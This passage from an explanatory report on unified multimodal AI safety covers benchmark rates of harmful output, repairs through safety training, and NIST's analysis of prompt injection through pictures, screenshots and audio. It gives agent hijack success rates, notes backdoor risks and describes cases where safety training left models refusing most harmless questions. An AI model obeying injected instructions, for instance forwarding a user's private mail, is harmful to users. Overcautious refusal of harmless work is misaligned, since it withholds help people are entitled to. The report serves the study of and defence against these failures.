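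Three models judged the outputs, and their average ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.96). The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs, averaged so that each category of harm counts equally. A dash means the model wasn't tested on the task.

| Model | Picture from text | Edited picture | Combined pictures | Series of edits | Text from text | Multimodal understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
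| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| Bagel | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 42.0 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 39.9 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (text output only) | – | – | – | – | 48.7 | 43.6 |

Image outputs were less safe than text outputs for both commercial systems and most of the open models. Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 were exceptions on average across all their tasks. They were comparatively safe on the most demanding image tasks, combining pictures and making a series of edits, possibly because they sometimes failed to carry out the request.

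The image tasks can be compared fairly with each other because they share descriptions, but the text tasks come from different descriptions, with different categories of harm. The Gemini figures also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The gap between the image and text results therefore fairly describes what users would get, but it doesn't measure how safety training carries over inside one network.

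In these tests, when GPT-5 refused to write a harmful text, the refusal usually came from the model itself. When GPT-5 or Gemini refused to make a picture, it was always because the surrounding system had blocked the request or returned an error. Neither model's own training led it to decline a picture request in words.

Greater ability can also make a model look less safe. Show-o2 produced harmful text in 54.1% of cases, against 15.5% for its predecessor, Show-o. On questions that required it to write about an image, Show-o produced no harmful text, but it didn't refuse either. Its average risk rating was 1.00, where 0 means a refusal and 1 a harmless answer. Show-o uses an older and weaker language model, Phi-1.5, and probably gave no harmful answers because it wasn't capable of them. Lee, Cho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between four models' scores on a test of multimodal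 reasoning and their rates of harmful text, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

### Whether unification is the cause

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* calls the loss "unification-induced safety degradation", but the researchers clarify in the appendix that the term covers the whole conversion process, including new data, new objectives and a changed architecture. They don't claim to have isolated one cause. They also say that unified models generally receive no further safety training after the conversion. Of the nine open unified models they tested, they mark only Chameleon as safety-trained.

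Some of the models had little safety training to lose. The researchers contrast Janus-Pro, which gave safe outputs for 63.5% of harmful text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which did so for 97.8%. But DeepSeek-VL-Chat had received safety training, while Janus-Pro was built from a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant. A fairer comparison is DeepSeek-VL-Base, which started from the same base model, can read images but not generate them, and isn't marked as safety-trained. It scored 64.8%, almost the same as Janus-Pro.

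The models derived from Qwen did start with safety training, so they are better evidence of a real loss, but the size of that loss depends on the requests tested. Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images but doesn't generate them, gave safe outputs for 98.7% of Uni-SafeBench's harmful text requests. On UniSAFE's text requests it failed 48.7% of the time, and Bagel and Show-o2 did only about 5 or 6 points worse. Uni-SafeBench's text requests extend an older collection of blunt demands, while UniSAFE places the harmful element in a natural-looking context so that simple filters don't catch it. Qwen's safety training may have covered mainly blunt requests, in which case conversion to a unified model removed a protection that was already narrow. This comparison is only suggestive, because Qwen2.5-VL is related to the unified models but isn't their exact starting point.

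The choice of judge affects the cross-task comparisons more than the comparison with Qwen. Uni-SafeBench repeated its evaluation with a 235-billion-weight judge, which marked 31.2% of outputs as contextually unsafe, compared with 23.3% for the smaller judge. The rate rose only from 21.7% to 22.2% for harmful text requests, but from 31.4% to 42.0% for questions in which both the image and the text were harmful.

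Safety can also decline when a model learns to read images but not to generate them. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) taught LLaMA-2 Chat, a safety-trained language model from Meta, to read images. They first removed unsafe text and images from the training data, but the rate of harmful answers to text-only prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, a loss of safety about as large as Bagel's. Some of the lost caution was excessive, since the original model refused 68.0% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous and the adapted model refused 19.6%.

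Extra training can also weaken safety when it involves no new modality. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) studied text models and found that their refusals were least durable when the safety examples resembled the later training task. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) took three models that could already process audio and trained them further on harmless recordings. Compliance with harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.1%, and the kind of recording that weakened safety most depended on the model's audio encoder. Since harmless additional training can weaken safety in a text model or an audio model, the drop from Qwen to Bagel is not enough to show that unification was the cause.

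Text-only tests can also miss damage from training on images. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) trained a small number of extra weights on a dataset of faces. The resulting model's misalignment score was 1.2 on text questions, close to the original model's, but 39.1 on questions with images. With many more extra weights, the scores were 41.2 on text questions and 70.7 on questions with images.

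A controlled experiment would start with several copies of one safety-trained language model. The first would stay as it was. The second would train on the captions and answers from a multimodal dataset with the pictures removed. The third would train on the same text with the pictures, learning to read them but not to draw them. The fourth would learn to do both. If $S$ is the percentage of safe outputs for each version, the total loss divides into three parts:

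$$S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unified}} = (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{text}}) + (S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{read}}) + (S_{\text{read}} - S_{\text{unified}})$$

The first part is the effect of ordinary further training, the second is the effect of image input, and the third is the effect of learning to generate images. For Bagel, the total is 46.7 points, and nobody knows how much each part contributes. To measure each part, the trained versions would need the same number of training steps and the same freedom to change the original weights. Otherwise, the unified version might lose more safety because its training changed it more.

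Each trained version would then receive the same round of safety training. If they all ended equally safe without refusing more harmless requests, the lack of this training would be the main reason that today's open models do badly. If the unified version remained less safe, or became safe only by refusing too much, the case against unification would be much stronger. A network that learned every modality from scratch, as ERNIE 5.0 did, has no earlier safety training to lose, so it matters only whether its safety training covers all the modalities.

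### Speech and combined inputs

Safety training that works on text may work less reliably on other inputs. *MMAligner* (2026) gave four open models unsafe requests in two forms with the same meaning, one as text alone and one as text with an image. The average refusal rate fell by 31.6% when an image was included, and two LLaVA models then refused fewer than 5% of the requests. *SafeMT* (2025) found the same pattern in every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision.

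Speech doesn't always make models less safe. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gave models the same prompts as text and as speech. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech, and Alibaba's Qwen2 to text, though the differences were small. When the output is speech, a language model can be safer than a specialized text-to-speech system. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) found that conventional text-to-speech systems read harmful text aloud, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused more than 80% of the harmful text in one collection.

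Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of inputs in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, pictures, video, speech and combinations of these, which gave 23,328 items. They then tested 11 models that can process sound and images together.

A model won't give a harmful answer to a recording it can't make out, so Pan and colleagues first asked each model to describe the input and counted only the items it understood. The table gives the percentage of those items that led to a harmful answer. "Three kinds" means text, sound and either a picture or video together.

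| Model | One kind of input | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

VITA-1.5 was among the safest models when given one kind of input, but among the less safe when given two. Gemini 3 Pro gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro when given three kinds of input together, so safety on combined inputs doesn't necessarily improve with each generation. The models in this test are older than Google's Gemini 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni.

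Pan and colleagues also calculated how consistent each model's safety score is across the 24 forms. The score runs from 0 to 1, falling with harmful answers and rising with refusals. Consistency is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores, so it equals 1 when every form gets the same score. Unified-IO 2, the least safe model, had the highest consistency, 0.83, because it was unsafe in nearly every form. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two safest models, came next with 0.82. High consistency is therefore useful only when a model is already safe in at least one modality.

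In these tests, the different inputs repeat or support a single harmful request. A model may also need several inputs to judge whether a situation is dangerous. *MCBench* (2026) tests this with combinations of vision, speech and other sounds.

### Repairing the gaps

Pan and colleagues tried seven existing fixes on MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the weaker models. Three change how the model produces answers without retraining it. The other four retrain it on safety examples, two using only text and two using images with text. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers with some of these fixes.

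| Repair | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| ECSO, which detects harmful answers and asks for safer ones | 15.6 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 34.2 |
| Training on text (HH-Harmless) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| Training on images with text (VLGuard) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| Training on images with text (SPA-VL) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

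Safety training does carry over between modalities, though not completely. VLGuard's examples contain no speech, but training on them cut harmful answers to spoken requests by about two thirds. Even text-only examples cut them by nearly half. The improvement was largest for the kind of input used in training. To measure it, Pan and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect safety score each repair recovered:

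$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

With VLGuard, the score for images with text rose from 0.29 to 0.78, which closed 69% of the gap ($0.49/0.71$). The gap closed by 57% for speech with text and by 51% for all three together. The repairs reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on a test of understanding across modalities fell from 44.8% to 43.7% with VLGuard and to 42.6% with SPA-VL.

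Pan and colleagues converted the safety examples in two of the datasets into every combination of inputs, but the models trained on them improved only slightly on those trained with the original examples. The same number of examples also recovered the least safety when image, speech and text were combined. Developers may therefore need more examples for complicated inputs, or training that targets the reasoning those inputs require.

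The order of training also matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared two ways of using VLGuard's safety examples to train the LLaMA-2 model they had taught to read images.

| Training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reading only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

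Mixing in the examples protected the model against harmful requests with images but left most of the damage on text-only requests. Adding them afterwards fixed both problems, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions, slightly more than the overcautious original. Its average score on three tests of image understanding also fell from 64 to 42, almost entirely because its score on one of them fell from 61 to 2.

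To keep the benefits without the worst of the cost, Lee, Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{helpful}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model with safety examples added afterwards, and $\theta_{\text{helpful}}$ is a version trained further on conversations about images. The merged model was about as safe as the first and kept most of the second's ability with images. Merging requires no further training, but it only works when the two models share an architecture and origin, as these do.

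A newer approach targets particular layers. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) tested an alignment method on different layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On one benchmark, the overall score was 87.9 when the method targeted layers 15 to 17, 84.0 for layers 4 to 6, and 83.2 for layers 23 to 25. This comparison helps a developer choose which layers to target, but it doesn't measure how much safer the method makes the model.

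A developer also needs to know whether a repaired model has started refusing harmless requests in the new modality. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests this for speech by pairing spoken words that sound harmful by themselves with background audio that makes their innocent meaning clear. A model that processes the whole recording could therefore be safer and more helpful on these requests than one that receives only a transcript.

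These repairs all concern how a model answers, but a model that also generates images needs safety training for those too. Safety training can cover image output, as it did in OpenAI's thinking mode for images, but the developer has to provide it there. The open models show that training a language model to refuse in words doesn't teach it what to leave out of a picture.

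## How a unified model changes the ways it can be attacked

Refusal training deals with users who ask for something harmful, but an attack can also come from material that an innocent user asks the model to process. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else. If the assistant obeys, the page's author has carried out a prompt injection.

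In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes much of the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Developers can mark which parts of the input come from the user and train the model to give them priority, but nothing in the transformer enforces that priority.

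A unified model adds pictures and sound to the same sequence as text. Suppose the sketch for Siân's Bikes came from a designer the user has never met, and a note in its margin asks for a link to an unrelated site. The model can't ignore all writing in pictures, because the headings in the sketch belong on the page. It can't ignore instructions in sound either, because the user made the request by speaking. It has to work out which words express what the user wants.

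### The attack surface, channel by channel

| | Pipeline | Unified model |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can feed in | Pictures and sound, but the language model receives only a caption and a transcript | Pictures and sound, which reach the backbone as tokens or vectors |
| Where instructions and data mix | In the text that each component passes on | In the backbone's own sequence |
| Where a filter can stand | At the entrance, at the exit and at every text handoff | At the entrance and the exit, with only vectors in between |
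| What the output can do | Each component produces one kind of output, and software decides where it goes | One network may produce text, pictures and speech, alone or together |
| What a supplier can tamper with | Any of several components | Fewer components, each with more influence |

Much of the right-hand column applies to any model that reads images, whether or not it can generate them. This includes late-fusion models, because the added encoder passes vectors to the language model instead of a caption. Models that answer only in text, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, must also handle instructions inside pictures.

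A pipeline of separate models is also vulnerable, since an attacker can inject instructions at every handoff. A captioner that copies out a note in an image's margin passes it to the language model as ordinary text, perhaps with no sign that a stranger wrote it. A speech recogniser may transcribe a television in the next room as if the user had spoken. The transcript then leaves out the sound of the voices, which a model that receives the audio could use to tell them apart, if trained to.

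The harm also depends on what happens to the output. NIST points out that software may put a model's output unchecked into a web page or run it as a command. The danger is greater with an agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. An injected instruction could make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, and the user might never find out because the agent's final answer can look normal. A smaller problem is that generated images can contain writing, which a text filter can't check unless other software reads the image first.

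### Why pictures and sound are harder to screen

A text filter receives the same characters as the model it protects, but an image filter has its own encoder, which may discard a detail that the model's encoder keeps. Images also give attackers far more room for tampering, because even a small photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing.

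According to NIST, an attack on one modality can compromise a model that receives pictures, sound and text together. The untouched inputs may contradict the altered one, but this doesn't reliably protect the model. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several modalities at once. Developers usually defend against attacks by training the model on examples of them, a method called adversarial training, but this may become too expensive as the combinations of modalities multiply. NIST concludes that defences built around changes to a single modality are unlikely to be robust.

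A request can be harmful even when no single input is. Some UniSAFE requests combined harmless pictures into a harmful one, and others reached a harmful picture through a series of edits. Lee and colleagues warn that filters often miss such cases if they check one modality or one step at a time.

A multimodal model can act as the filter and examine everything together. NIST cautions that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. If 10% of attacks succeed against a model and its filter misses 10%, then 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when both fail on the same inputs.

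Developers have published little about how well image guardrails work. Platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, and the makers of those classifiers disclosed almost nothing about their accuracy. In November 2026 OpenAI released such a classifier with a model card that includes evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives the field, for the first time, the information it needs to use such a system as effectively as possible. The classifier covers only this category of image, and detecting instructions aimed at a model is a different task.

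### The transcript as a checkpoint

In a speech pipeline, the language model receives only a transcript, so a filter can check its whole input. Another filter can check the written answer before anyone hears it. The developer of a speech-to-speech model can also produce a transcript for a filter to check, but the model still works from the audio, so anything the transcript omits or gets wrong can reach the model unchecked.

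OpenAI accepted this limitation with GPT-4o in 2024. It ran its existing text filter on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked the reply if the filter found certain serious kinds of harm. It added other filters for things a transcript can't show, including one that detected music and a voice classifier that ran while the model was speaking.

In OpenAI's tests, the voice classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. In English, 96% of its alarms were correct, but that share would be lower in ordinary use if such departures are rarer there than in the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

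GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on 95% of OpenAI's safety tests in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI made the audio tests by having a speech synthesiser read the text tests aloud, then scored a transcript of each reply. The results show that the model's refusals carried over from typed to spoken words, but OpenAI noted that the tests may not capture the effects of intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that safety weakened with poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions, conditions the tests largely left out. Speech recognisers make more mistakes in noisy rooms, so the model and the transcript filter could fail at the same time.

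Live speech also leaves less time for checking. A pipeline can check a sentence before converting it to speech. If the filter instead runs while the speech is playing, the user may hear the start of a bad answer before the software cuts it off. Holding the sound back briefly would solve this, but would bring back some of the delay that speech-to-speech models were designed to remove.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a filter can still read the Thinker component's answer, but it cannot read the user's speech because the Thinker receives that directly.

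OpenAI's newer voice models have more protection. In its 2026 system card for GPT-Live-1, OpenAI describes the safeguards as "designed to be on par with the existing safety stack for text models", with checks on inputs and generated outputs and some new measures for voice. That is a design goal, and researchers would need to compare typed and spoken attacks to show whether the protection is equal in practice. For GPT-Realtime-2, Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers* that classifiers monitor each session and can halt a conversation, and that OpenAI's customers can add their own guardrails.

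OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, promotes the model as a way to simplify voice agents, because it can listen and speak at the same time. But GPT-Live-1 still passes some work to other models and tools, which brings back some handoffs. Software can check a request at each handoff before it is carried out, but an injected instruction can also reach another system this way.

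### How often injected instructions succeed

Screenshots have become an important route for injection because some agents use a computer by looking at its screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent of this kind, which interpreted screenshots and used buttons, menus and text fields as a person would. Everything visible on the screen becomes input for such an agent, including advertisements and messages from strangers. Because earlier research had concentrated on text, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2026) built *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 test cases for visual attacks. The agents they consider can click, type and run any command on the user's machine.

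Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results for agents that use browsers and screens. The table's figures come from two VentureBeat articles, *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. In the screen and browser tests, the models reasoned at length before acting. A dash means the articles' comparison gives no figure.

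| Model and setting | What the figure measures | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | Success within 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | Success at the first attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | Successful share of attempts | 50.7% | – |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Successful share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
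| Mythos Preview, browser | Successful share of attempts | 5.9% | – |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most of the screen tests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the two settings also differ in their tasks and in the actions the model can take. Browser results are even harder to interpret because a browser agent may receive a page's text as well as a picture of it. A cleaner test would give one model the same injected instruction as text, as a screenshot and as speech, and keep everything else the same.

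The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 17.8% per attempt, eight attempts would reach 79%. Opus 4.6 needed about 200, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and rarely or never in others. The formula therefore gives something close to a worst case. For Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on, a rate of 0.5% per attempt could give an attacker up to a 63% chance of success within 200 attempts. A low rate per attempt protects a user who encounters one malicious page much better than it protects someone who is attacked repeatedly.

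Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

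OpenAI's published tests have been narrower. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found only one set of prompt injection results, covering known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools or outside content. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

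In independent tests, resistance to indirect injection varies widely between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives figures from Gray Swan's public tracker, which tests models with 15 indirect injection attacks. The probability of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models close behind, but 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores don't measure the visual channel separately, but Carbon's low rate shows that a model can accept many modalities and still resist injection well, at least in the forms Gray Swan tested.

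Comparable figures for instructions hidden in sound are hard to find. GPT-4o's 93% figure came from harmful requests that users made themselves, so it is weak evidence of how a voice assistant would respond to instructions it overhears from someone else.

A score of 0% also doesn't mean that a model is immune. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to search for new attacks. It uses what that model finds to make later models more robust. NIST cites a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of behaving badly, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Attackers may not find that prompt, and good defences make it harder to find, but testing can't show that it doesn't exist.

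### Fewer suppliers to trust

Using a unified model can reduce the risk that a supplier delivers a compromised model. A company that builds a voice assistant from a speech recogniser, an image captioner, a language model and a speech synthesiser may depend on four suppliers. If each had an independent 1% chance of delivering a compromised model, the chance that at least one did so would be nearly 4%. With a unified model from one supplier, the chance would be 1%, and the company would have fewer connections to secure.

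However, the four-part system may limit the damage. A compromised synthesiser can change what the user hears, but it can't rewrite a web page's code unless the software gives it access. A compromised unified model could do both, and the same flaw would affect every other product built on it.

Tampering with a model is also hard to detect. NIST notes that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, can survive a customer's fine-tuning and further safety training. An organisation may not be able to audit a model's weights the way it would audit open-source software.

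A buyer of one unified model may still rely on several suppliers, because many of these models contain encoders or tokenizers from other developers. Qwen3-Omni's Talker, for example, apparently uses Mimi's codes. Training from scratch removes that dependence, but NIST observes that multimodal systems need a large amount of data for each modality and that usually no single organisation controls all of it. Artists already have tools that alter their pictures to disrupt unauthorised training, and NIST warns that malicious users could use these tools to attack image models.

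### Separating what a model reads from what it can do

Since no current defence stops every injection, NIST suggests that developers design systems assuming some will succeed. Developers can give different models different permissions, or let a model handle untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

For Siân's Bikes, one model with no tools could examine the sketch and return a fixed list of headings, buttons and positions. A second model, which never receives the picture, could write and publish the page from that list and the user's request. The list would have no field for a note in the margin asking for an extra link, but the attacker could still try to disguise the note as a heading, so a filter should check the list.

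Both jobs could use the same weights in separate sessions, since the protection comes from the permissions and the interface. The model can therefore work safely inside something like a pipeline, but the developer gives up part of the reason for using a unified model. The list would lose any detail of the drawing that it has no field for, as a caption would.

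## How much more there is to evaluate

A model that refuses a typed request may grant the same request when it comes as a photograph with a spoken question, so testers have to try both. The number of such combinations grows quickly as a model gains modalities. Each modality can be present or absent in a request, and at least one must be present, so $n$ input modalities allow $2^n-1$ kinds of input. The same applies to $m$ output modalities:

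$$\text{combinations} = (2^n-1)(2^m-1)$$

A model with three input types and three output types has 7 × 7 = 49 combinations to evaluate, because there are seven ways to choose one or more of three types. With four of each, there are 15 × 15 = 225. Products on sale have fewer. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images and answers in text, so it has three. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text, images and video as inputs and text and video as outputs, so Omni has 21. If Omni gained the image and audio output that Google has promised, and also accepted audio, it would have 225.

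### The number of trials

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each test request, independently of the others. It passes $k$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%, testers need enough passes that a model failing 1% of the time would have had at most a 5% chance of the same record:

$$0.99^k \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

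That means about 300 trials without a failure for each combination. Covering 49 combinations takes 14,700 trials for each type of harm, and covering 225 takes 67,500. If there is a single failure, that combination needs 473 trials instead of 299.

Even this gives 95% confidence for only one combination at a time. To be 95% confident about all 49 together, testers could allow each one a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%. Each combination would then need 686 trials, or about 33,600 in all.

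A two-turn conversation in which each turn can use any of the 49 combinations has 2,401 possible paths, which would take about 720,000 trials to test. The formula also counts one picture and two pictures as the same input, even though GPT-5 failed more often on UniSAFE when combining two pictures than when editing one.

Computers can run tests on this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, several times the 14,700 trials above. Writing realistic harmful requests and judging the answers is harder. For UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues collected 20 harmful elements for each subcategory of harm, had Gemini 2.5 Pro build scenarios around them, and filtered the results by hand. The 781 descriptions of harmful pictures cover seven categories, about 112 per category. A model that passed all 112 could still have a true failure rate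 of 2.6%.

### When a sample is enough

Testers may not need 300 trials for every combination if the combinations fail in the same ways. A network might recognise a harmful request the same way whatever form it arrives in, so a weakness found in text would also appear in speech. Testers could then draw 300 requests in total, at random, from all 49 combinations.

Such a sample can show that the average failure rate is low, but it can miss one bad combination. If a model failed a quarter of the time in one of 49 combinations and never in the others, its average failure rate would be about 0.5%, and 300 random trials would have a 22% chance of finding no failures.

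A less drastic shortcut is to assume that failures depend on one input modality and one output modality. With three of each, there are nine pairs to test, which takes 2,700 trials. Also testing inputs two at a time raises this to 18 combinations and 5,400 trials. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that testing up to two inputs at a time would be enough for some models. VITA-1.5 gave harmful answers almost as often with two kinds of input as with three, so tests with two would have predicted the rate with three. MiniCPM-o 2.6 did clearly worse with three. Testers can't know which pattern a new model follows until they have tried some of the larger combinations.

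Similar average rates don't prove that failures are shared, either. GPT-5 failed on 26.4% of UniSAFE's requests to make a picture from text and 34.8% of its requests to combine pictures. About 9% of the descriptions would fail both ways if the failures were unrelated, compared with 26% if every description that failed from text also failed in combination. UniSAFE is well suited to measuring this overlap because each description appears in all four picture tasks.

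Sampling is easier to justify for a safeguard that does the same job whatever the input. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a monitor checks every finished picture before the user sees it. Its chance of catching a gory picture probably depends more on the picture than on whether the request included a photograph. Sampling is least reliable against attackers, who can search for the weakest combination and keep using it.

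Testers can also work in two stages. They could first run 30 trials in each of 49 combinations, or 1,470 in total. A combination that fails 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of failing at least once in those 30 trials. Testers could then use the rest of their budget on the combinations where failures appeared.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. The table compares OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT Images 2.5 with three from Google DeepMind: *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), which covers a speech model, and the first version of *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), from May.

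| Model | Inputs → outputs | Combinations | Published results on harmful content | Evidence on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images → text | 3 | Conversations, actions by agents, and requests combining text and images | OpenAI's assessment, which put it at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text, images, audio, video → text | 15 | Text, several languages, and images | Inferred from Gemini 3.7 Flash |
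| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Text, images, audio, video → text, audio | 45 | No scores | Inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Text, images → images | 3 | Eight named groups of harm and an "other" group | Biology and cybersecurity tests answered in pictures |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, audio, video → video with sound | 15 | No scores | None given |

The two OpenAI cards report tests run under different conditions. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on harmful content without the surrounding safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, but tested Images 2.5 with its filters on. Comparing the results therefore can't show whether text or images are safer.

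Gemini 3.8 Flash has the clearest gap between what a model accepts and what its card covers. Of its 15 kinds of input, 12 include sound or video, but the card gives no safety score for either. For Flash Live, Google DeepMind lists six policies on harmful content, covering child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and unsound medical advice. It also describes automated and human safety evaluations, so it may have tested sound and video without publishing the scores.

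Google DeepMind does publish scores for Flash Live's abilities, and those scores depend heavily on how long the model thinks. On a test of reasoning about speech, it answered 95.9% of questions correctly at the highest thinking setting and 70.5% at the lowest. If safety varies as much between settings, each setting needs its own safety tests.

The groups in OpenAI's image tests are small. In the extremism group, Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, let no harmful pictures through, while Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 2.56%. That rate fits one failure in a set of only 39 prompts. If Sunburst passed all 39, its true failure rate on prompts of this kind could still be as high as 7.4%.

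### Dangerous capabilities tested in text

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists the domains that the company's Frontier Safety Framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

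Google DeepMind did not run these tests on Flash Live. It reasoned that Flash Live was unlikely to reach any of the framework's critical levels because it is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of them. In its August card for the Gemini 3.5 Audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) also relies on evaluations of two models that answer in text, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

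This reasoning is fairly strong for biology, because a voice model that knows less about pathogens than a text model is unlikely to give more dangerous advice about them. It is weaker for manipulation. A warm or urgent voice might influence people more than the same words on a screen, so a test of manipulation would need to include the voice.

OpenAI went further and tested Images 2.5 directly, on biology as well as cybersecurity. It had the model draw its answers and graded only the final answer in each picture. The results stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both fields. This method measures what a user could learn from the model's pictures, but it may underestimate the network's capabilities, since the network could compute the right answer and draw it illegibly.

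Instead of reporting a test result for AI self-improvement, OpenAI argued that an image model can't create and run code in the way self-improvement would require. That argument is reasonable for a model that only generates images, but it would not apply to a unified model that generates images and writes code with the same weights.

Google's newer cards may cover more. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 3.8 Audio models on 24 September and one for Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November.

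### What an update can change

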